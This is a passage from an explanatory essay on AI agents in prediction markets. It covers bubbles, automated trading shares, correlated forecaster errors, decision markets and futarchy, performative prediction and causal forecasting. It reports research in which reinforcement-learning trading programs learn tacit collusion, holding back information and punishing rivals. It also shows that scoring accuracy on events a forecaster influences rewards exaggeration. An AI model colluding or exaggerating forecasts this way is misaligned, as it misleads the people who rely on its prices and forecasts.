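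Results from other experiments differ on how common bubbles are. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), models mostly kept prices near the true value. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), they predicted that past price rises would continue and produced bubbles, though different prompts could change this. The results depend on the model, the prompt and the other traders. Bubbles are a smaller worry for an agent that reads event contract prices than for one that reads share prices, because an event contract can't cost more than a dollar and usually settles soon at a fixed value. The risk is greatest when settlement is years away and traders buy mainly to resell.

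Collusion makes prices less informative in another way. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated trading programs that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and are much simpler than language models. The programs learned to hold back from trading on what they knew, which kept their profits above competitive levels, even though they couldn't communicate. This can happen in two ways. In one, each program trades cautiously until an unusual price suggests that another has traded aggressively, then trades aggressively itself as a punishment. In the other, which Fair Observer describes as "homogenized learning biases", the programs learn the same mistaken habits.

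Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement, and the programs made none. Whether they agreed matters to a regulator, but hardly at all to an agent reading the price. Suppose a contract on a tariff trades at 62 cents, and two programs have information that the tariff is 80% likely. If they compete, they push the price close to 80 cents. If each holds back to keep its purchases cheap, the price might stop at 70, less than half of the way to 80. Nobody has shown that this happens on Kalshi or Polymarket, where any other trader with the same information could buy and push the price higher.

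### The case that AI traders improve prices

The opposing view is that AI traders will make prices more trustworthy. Astral Codex Ten argues that prediction markets have been limited mainly because few contracts offer enough money to be worth an expert's time. If AI forecasting costs almost nothing, hundreds of agents can bet on every question, including obscure ones, and drive the price's error down to "the theoretical minimum". And when two companies' AIs disagree, they can bet against each other, and their profits and losses can show which one forecasts better.

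The argument is strongest for thin markets, where even one competent agent would improve on a price that often nobody has checked for a week. It is weaker where many agents already trade, because hundreds of agents that make the same errors add little. Competition does reward an agent for being different, since a trader profits only by knowing something the price doesn't reflect. But the reward comes when the contract settles, too late to help anyone who relied on its price.

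Ross and colleagues' simulation supports both sides. Without the false comments, the price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced random traders, and it was most accurate when models made all the trades. But the models received an estimate of the true value every round, so the result shows that they can correct a price when given good information, but doesn't show whether they can find that information themselves.

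Programs also remove inconsistencies between prices. DL News reported on research that found almost $40 million of arbitrage profits on Polymarket over one year. Arbitrage means buying a combination of contracts that makes a profit whatever happens, such as a "yes" and a "no" that together cost less than a dollar. The most successful accounts traded like programs. Their trades make the prices consistent again, which helps anyone who reads them, but add no information about whether the event will happen.

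The share of trading done by programs depends on how it is measured. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026) examined 1.65 billion Polymarket trades between September 2025 and August 2026. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, counted an account as a machine if it placed orders in every hour of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Only 0.5% of accounts met this test, but they made 63% of trades and supplied 28% of the money. By August, trades with a machine on at least one side accounted for nearly half of the money traded.

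The machines' share falls sharply as the horizon grows:

| Time until settlement | Machines' share of the money |
|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 55% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 31% |
| An hour to a day | 26% |
| A day to a week | 19% |
| Over a week | 16% |

Dune's *polymarket fast markets* reports that in five-minute markets, 6,189 automated addresses made 56 million trades, while 43,898 casual ones made 166,000. But in the kind of market an importer would check for a tariff next month, people still supply most of the money.

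These figures count automation of every kind, and most of it may be simple programs that react quickly. An agent therefore can't use them to tell how many language models helped set a price. Bitquery's test also misses the kind of AI most likely to add information, one that researches a question for an hour and trades once.

Profits don't show that trading programs forecast better than people. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, by Silverman, Popper and Patino, reports that high-volume accounts on Polymarket made $131 million between the start of 2025 and April 2026. But it also describes research by Joshua Della Vedova, which found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often and lost because they bought later and at worse prices. Over nine days in August 2026, the accounts Bitquery classified as machines lost $473,000 before fees, while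 everyone else gained. The two analyses use different definitions and periods, so they don't contradict each other. Both suggest that today's programs mainly contribute speed. A price on a busy exchange is therefore more likely to be up to date than it used to be, but not necessarily better informed.

### What agents and their owners can do

Agents that forecast without access to prices or one another's answers can't copy them, but they can still make the same errors. Spiro's three models worked this way, and their errors were still highly correlated.

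Agents that discuss a question should also record their first estimates, because once they have read one another's arguments, their agreement is no longer independent confirmation. Free Systems had several models forecast whether the US government would release more documents about Jeffrey Epstein within days. After reading the others' reasoning, GPT-5.2 moved from 32% to 12% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 12% to 18%. Discussion can also correct mistakes. In another case, it persuaded Sonnet that a Christmas song did regularly reach the top ten.

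An agent can easily remove its own trades from the price on Hanson's automated market maker, because each contract moves the log odds by 1/b. If the price is 69 cents, b is 1,000 and the agent has bought 299 "yes" contracts, it subtracts 0.299 from the log odds of 0.789. The result converts to 62%, the price before it traded. On an order book, the agent can save the price before its first trade and adjust it for later news, or use the price on another exchange where it hasn't traded.

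The subtraction is exact only if nobody reacted to the agent's purchases. If other traders bought because they saw the price rise, the effect of their purchases remains in the adjusted price. If they sold to bring the price back down, subtracting the agent's contracts makes the adjusted price too low. A company that runs thousands of agents should subtract all of their trades together, which requires a shared record. It can't do this for another company's agents, even if they run on the same model.

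Using varied models helps less than one might hope. Begin and colleagues tried several ways to make ten agents less alike:

| Ten agents | Error correlation | Independent agents they are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same settings | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| Same model, varied randomness | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| Same model, ten different roles | 0.44 | 2.1 |
| Two families of models | 0.40 | 2.2 |

Varying the randomness of the answers lowered accuracy by about four points, while giving the agents roles such as sceptic or domain expert did not lower it. But even with the best mixture, ten agents were only as informative as little more than two independent ones. At a correlation of 0.4, three agents are already as informative as 1.7 independent ones, so an owner with money for ten should probably run three and spend the rest on evidence that other agents lack. The importer would learn more from calling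 a freight broker than from having a tenth agent read the same court filing.

Paying for new information addresses the cause of the problem, because it rewards an agent for improving the price instead of matching it. Hanson's market maker already does this. In the earlier example with b at 1,000, the first agent to move the price from 62 cents to the true 80 expects to earn $76. A copy that arrives a minute later with the same evidence earns nothing, and neither does an agent that leaves the price at 62 cents. A company can compare its own agents the same way without trading by scoring each forecast on how much it improves on the price. Ranking the agents by accuracy alone would reward copying the price, as it does on ForecastBench.

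Paying agents for information also has limits. Rewarding whoever comes first encourages agents to race to read the same public announcement instead of doing slower work that might uncover something new. And some information will stay out of the price however large the reward, because the importer may not want its agent to reveal what a supplier wrote in confidence.

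## How to use a price when the decision affects the outcome

The importer's shipping date has no effect on whether the government imposes a tariff, so its agent can treat the contract's price as a forecast of something outside its control. But when regulators and company boards act on a price, they often change the event it forecasts, and traders know this when they trade.

### When no price is correct

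Suppose a bank has an 80% chance of failing this year, and a loan from its regulator would cut that to 10%. The regulator lends whenever a contract that pays $1 if the bank fails trades above 50 cents. Any price above 50 cents therefore triggers the loan and should fall to 10 cents, while any price at or below 50 cents leaves the bank without a loan and should be 80 cents. Economists call a price that stays right after everyone has reacted to it a fixed point, and this contract doesn't have one, even if the traders know everything about the bank.

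The trouble arises because the regulator's behaviour changes suddenly at 50 cents. If the regulator instead lent with a probability equal to the price, the chance of failure would be 0.8 − 0.7 × price, which equals the price when the price is 47 cents. A company with deposits at the bank could then use 47% as its own probability, because that figure already accounts for a possible loan. The regulator should not use it, because the bank's chance of failure without a loan is still 80%.

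*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) explains how share prices can mislead a board in the same way. Suppose a board wants to replace its chief executive if the company is worth less than $100 a share under its current one, and a replacement would add $20. A company worth $90 will be worth $110 once the board acts. A company already worth $110 needs no change. Both should trade at $110, so the board can't tell from the price which kind of company it has.

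The board can tell whether the company is worth $90 or $110 if its own estimate is always less than $10 off, because no estimate then fits both values. Bond and colleagues find that a board with somewhat worse information may misread the price and act too often or too rarely. If the board's information is very poor, there may be no consistent set of prices. An agent with a poor forecast should usually rely more on the market, but an agent advising this board needs good information of its own before it can use the price.

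Bond and colleagues also consider a second contract, which pays $1 if the decision-maker intervenes. Suppose the failure contract trades at 10 cents. If the intervention contract trades near $1, the bank is in danger and traders expect a rescue. If it trades near zero, the bank is sound. The regulator needs both prices to distinguish these cases, and the method works provided that everyone can verify whether the regulator intervened. Committing in advance to a rule based only on the share price works less well. In the $20 example, the board would make the wrong decision over a range of company values at least $20 wide.

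### Why reacting to a price can make it less informative

Even when a correct price exists, officials who use it may learn less from it than they expect. *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2011) models traders who dislike risk and a government that helps weak firms. Help based on the government's own inspections partly protects a trader who bought shares in a firm that turns out to be weaker than its price implied, so traders are more willing to bet on what they know. Help based on the price gives no such protection, because traders can already see the price when they trade. As the government relies more on the price, informed traders bet less and the price contains less information.

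The result reverses if the government makes weak firms weaker, for example by closing troubled banks. Its inspectors then add to traders' risk, and relying on the price makes the price more informative. But when the government gives weak firms moderate help, it does best to commit in advance to giving the price less weight than would seem right after seeing it. Bond and Goldstein suggest that an overconfident official might naturally give the price less weight.

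The published version of the paper, Bond and Goldstein (2015), uses a different model but also finds that governments should sometimes limit their reliance on prices. Siemroth (2018), in *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets*, points out that the published model doesn't allow cases like the bank contract, where no price is correct. His own model allows them and suggests that price-based policy works better when the policy has only a small effect on the asset's value.

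For an agent advising a regulator, a market's past accuracy is a poor guide if traders set the earlier prices before they expected the regulator to use them. Acting on a price also gives people a new reason to manipulate it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A computer model's forecast, like a price, can influence the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. For example, a bank charges a higher interest rate to a borrower its model rates as risky, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

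Suppose the chance of default is 60% plus one-fifth of the model's forecast. A bank that forecasts 60% finds that 72% of borrowers default. It updates its forecast to 72%, finds that 74.4% default, and soon settles at 75%, where the forecast matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it produces would leave it unchanged. They prove that retraining leads to a stable model if small changes in the model have only small effects on outcomes and the measure of error used in training meets certain conditions. Otherwise retraining may never settle. A forecaster that kept updating on the regulator's behaviour would alternate between 80% and 10% forever.

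An unstable forecast can score better than a stable one. If the bank forecasts 83% instead of the stable 75%, the chance of default rises to about 77%. The forecast is wrong by more than six points, but its expected Brier score improves from 0.188 to 0.183 because a more certain outcome is easier to predict. These figures adapt a coin-tossing example from the paper. An owner who rewards an agent for accuracy on events it can influence therefore also rewards it for exaggerating.

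### What a conditional price measures

Conditional markets seem to show a decision-maker what would happen under each option. One contract might pay $1 if a company succeeds after dismissing its chief executive, with all bets refunded if the board keeps the executive. A second contract would cover the case where the board keeps the executive. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2014), Robin Hanson guessed that setting up such markets on the share prices of the 500 largest US companies would cost about $1 million.

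The two prices can point to the wrong decision even if traders make no mistakes. Suppose that of 1,000 firms, half are sound and half are troubled. Boards know which kind of firm they run but traders don't. Boards dismiss the chief executive in 10% of sound firms and 90% of troubled ones:

| Firm and decision | Number of firms | Chance of success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, dismissed | 50 | 90% | 45 |
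| Troubled, dismissed | 450 | 30% | 135 |
| Sound, kept | 450 | 80% | 360 |
| Troubled, kept | 50 | 20% | 10 |

Dismissing the chief executive raises the chance of success by ten points in sound and troubled firms alike, so 60% of firms would succeed if they all did it and 50% if none did. But of the 500 firms that dismiss their chief executive, 180 succeed, so the price conditional on dismissal is 36 cents. Of the 500 that don't, 370 succeed, so the price conditional on keeping the chief executive is 74 cents. A board that compared the two prices would keep its chief executive.

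The conditional prices are accurate forecasts for someone who is only watching. An investor who knows only that a firm's board has dismissed its chief executive should put the firm's chance of success at 36%. But most of the difference between 36% and 74% comes from what the dismissal reveals about the firm. If traders could also see which firms were troubled, the prices for a troubled firm would be 30 cents after dismissal and 20 cents otherwise, and the board could safely compare them.

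Refunds also give traders less reason to correct a conditional price. If a dismissal is 10% likely, a trader who spots an error in the price conditional on dismissal can expect only a tenth of the usual profit.

### Is the flaw fatal to futarchy?

Hanson proposed futarchy, a system of government in which people vote on what they want to achieve and conditional markets choose the policies most likely to achieve it. Critics have long objected that conditional prices don't measure cause and effect. A 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, made the objection in general terms. The debate became much more active in June 2025, when the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the problem remains even if the market makes the decision.

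In Dynomight's example, people trade contracts on two coins, and each contract pays $1 if its coin lands heads. The market tosses the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. A should have the higher price, but traders will pay more for B if they might find out which kind of coin it is before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the market will toss it and they will collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and they will get their money back.

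Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, set up this market so that coin B's nature would be revealed a day before the close. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon bid coin B up to about 90%. The early prices were misleading, but by the close everyone knew which coin was better.

Dynomight then described a version in which the error can last until the decision. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that someone reveals coin B's nature. Until one of these happens, a contract on B is worth U, where

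U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41 × U).

The first half covers an early close, when B is tossed without anyone knowing which kind of coin it is. The second covers a reveal, after which the trader collects $1 if B always lands heads and gets a refund of U if it doesn't. Solving for U gives 74 cents, so an early close picks the wrong coin. Here the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss can be much larger. If B had only a 45% chance of being the kind that always lands heads, it would trade at 62 cents and still beat A.

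Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that these prices are badly biased, but replies that the bias arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. Organisations can avoid this by announcing when they are about to decide and by letting people with inside information trade. If they don't know when they will decide, they can run a new market before each time they might, with "wait" as one of the options. A contract on coin B that covers only a toss today is worth 59 cents, because nobody can learn anything before the toss.

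Manifold's newsletter also says the flaw is avoidable, and compares it to gerrymandering, which is a problem for democracies but not a reason to abandon them. It argues the coin example is artificial because traders know the exact odds, one option's secret comes out before the decision, and the market price determines the choice. In another experiment, Manifold's traders used conditional markets to choose moves in a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors, and won 4–3. The newsletter says this isn't a meaningful test, and random moves would have won half the time.

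Hanson's reply is convincing for an organisation that designs its own market and follows the price. It doesn't help much with the conditional contracts an agent is likely to find on an exchange, because the board or government making the decision usually has private information and hasn't promised to follow the price. In the firm example, there are no exact odds to learn and the market doesn't make the decision, but the prices still indicate the wrong choice.

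### Why traders may exaggerate

Choosing the option with the highest market price has another weakness, which remains even if no new information arrives. Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that when several traders use an automated market maker under this rule, a trader can always benefit from exaggerating.

Suppose policy A trades at its true value of 60 cents and policy B trades at 30 cents, but one trader knows that B has a 50% chance of success. If the trader corrects B's price to 50, the market still picks A, cancels the bets on B and pays the trader nothing. If the trader pushes B to 61 cents, the market picks B. On Hanson's automated market maker with b at 1,000, the trader's average profit is then

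1,000 × [0.5 × ln(0.61/0.30) + 0.5 × ln(0.39/0.70)] = $62.

The trader made money because the trade left the price closer to the true value than before. But the trade also pushed the price past that value, and everyone else gets a policy with a 50% chance of success instead of 60%.

### Paying for randomness

Randomising some decisions solves both problems. If a coin toss determines whether a firm keeps its chief executive, the decision is not evidence about whether the firm is troubled. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues also used randomness to remove the incentive to exaggerate. Their market gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides each trader's gain or loss by the probability of the chosen option. A bet on an option with a 5% chance therefore counts 20 times as much if that option is chosen. On average, this scaling offsets the low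 chance of the option being chosen, so traders earn the same as if every option could be tried. Chen and colleagues proved that their kind of market rewards honest forecasts only if every option has a chance above zero.

The chance can be tiny, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small probabilities make payments vary wildly and expose the organiser to large losses. Suppose the better of two policies succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the organiser sponsors a market maker with b at 1,000 that opens at 50 cents:

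| Chance of choosing the worse policy | Average reduction in success | Organiser's largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | $6,931 |
| 5% | 0.5 points | $13,863 |
| 1% | 0.1 points | $69,315 |

*Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that would pass this risk to a third party. Sealed forecasts may also make random choice unnecessary. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) has people report at the same time without seeing one another's answers. Under certain conditions, none of them can be sure which decision will follow, and this uncertainty serves the same purpose as the random choice. An owner with several AI agents could easily collect forecasts this way.

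Few boards would dismiss a chief executive at random. In Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson instead suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes an organisation would otherwise make. A commenter asks whether the contract would also have to be conditional on the decision being random. In the firm example, it would. Randomly cancelling 25 of the 500 dismissals lowers the price for firms that keep their chief executive only from 74 cents to 72, because most of those firms never planned a dismissal. But a contract that covers only the 25 cancelled dismissals would trade at 26 cents. The dismissals that went ahead trade at 36 cents, so the comparison gives the correct effect of dismissal, a gain of ten points. The cancellations result in 2.5 fewer successes per 1,000 firms.

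### What an agent should do with such a price

The agent should first ask whether its user is making the decision or only observing it. A supplier deciding whether to extend credit to a firm that has just dismissed its chief executive can defer to the 36-cent price, but the firm's board and anyone advising the board can't.

An agent that advises the board should estimate the chance of success under each option, holding the firm's condition fixed. If the board knows the firm is troubled, the comparison is 30% against 20%. If nobody knows the firm's condition, the agent should give sound and troubled firms the same weights under both options, which gives 60% against 50%. The agent can still check its estimates against the market prices. When it adds in how often boards dismiss chief executives in each kind of firm, its estimates should reproduce prices of about 36 and 74 cents. If they don't,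 either its estimates or the prices are wrong.

Without such estimates, the two prices reveal little about the effect of dismissal. They don't show how the 500 firms that kept their chief executives would have done if they had dismissed them, or how the other 500 would have done if they had kept theirs. Depending on those outcomes, dismissing every chief executive could be anything from 69 points worse than keeping them all to 31 points better.

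When news suddenly changes the chance of a decision, ordinary prices sometimes give better evidence of the decision's effect. Suppose a scandal raises the chance that a candidate withdraws by 80 points in a day, and the party's chance of winning rises by 8 points. Dividing 8 by 80 suggests that withdrawal raises the party's chance of winning by 10 points. Marginal Revolution's *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) could estimate how much a Democratic candidate named Platner was hurting the party because a market moved 87 points in a single day. This kind of estimate assumes that the news affected the party only by making withdrawal more likely. A scandal that also hurt the party's reputation would make withdrawal look less helpful than it was.

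The agent should also record which action its forecast assumes. Suppose it warns a regulator that each of 100 banks has an 80% chance of failing without a loan. The regulator lends to all of them, and ten fail. Scored as plain forecasts, the warnings get a very poor Brier score of 0.58, although all of them may have been right. If the agent instead forecasts an 80% chance of failure without a loan and 10% with one, the regulator can use the forecast, and the agent's owner can at least score the 10% against what happened.

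### Can AI systems answer conditional questions?

An AI system can make a conditional forecast without refunds or a market price, and several forecasting companies already offer such forecasts. The evidence on their accuracy is thin and not very encouraging. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand the idea. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still worse at conditional forecasting than top superforecasters. They wouldn't guess how the systems compared with an average smart person, and a new benchmark was still some months away. An agent's good record on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that it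 can forecast the effects of a decision.

AI forecasters can make the same mistake as conditional markets. An Astral Codex Ten post gives the example of asking an AI how likely two possible Democratic nominees, Gavin Newsom and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would be to win if nominated. The AI might reason that the party would nominate Ocasio-Cortez only in an economic crisis, when voters would blame the Republicans, and so give her a 90% chance of winning and Newsom 50%. Newsom might still be the stronger candidate in every situation. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, added explicitly causal forecasts after seeing a draft of the post.

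An AI can make a causal forecast by estimating the outcome separately for each combination of background conditions, then changing only the decision. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for an AI. Alexander says that at least one company tries something like this, but that nobody has studied how well it works. The choice of conditions matters more than their number. An AI that left out whether a firm was troubled would again get 36% against 74%. One that held fixed something the dismissal changes, such as staff morale afterwards, would miss part of the effect.

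Causal forecasts are hard to test because we can't see what would have happened under a different decision. The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times. They can then compare an AI's forecast with the decision's actual effect. A game is easier to forecast than an economy, but the tests could show whether an AI can distinguish a decision's effect from what the decision reveals about the situation.
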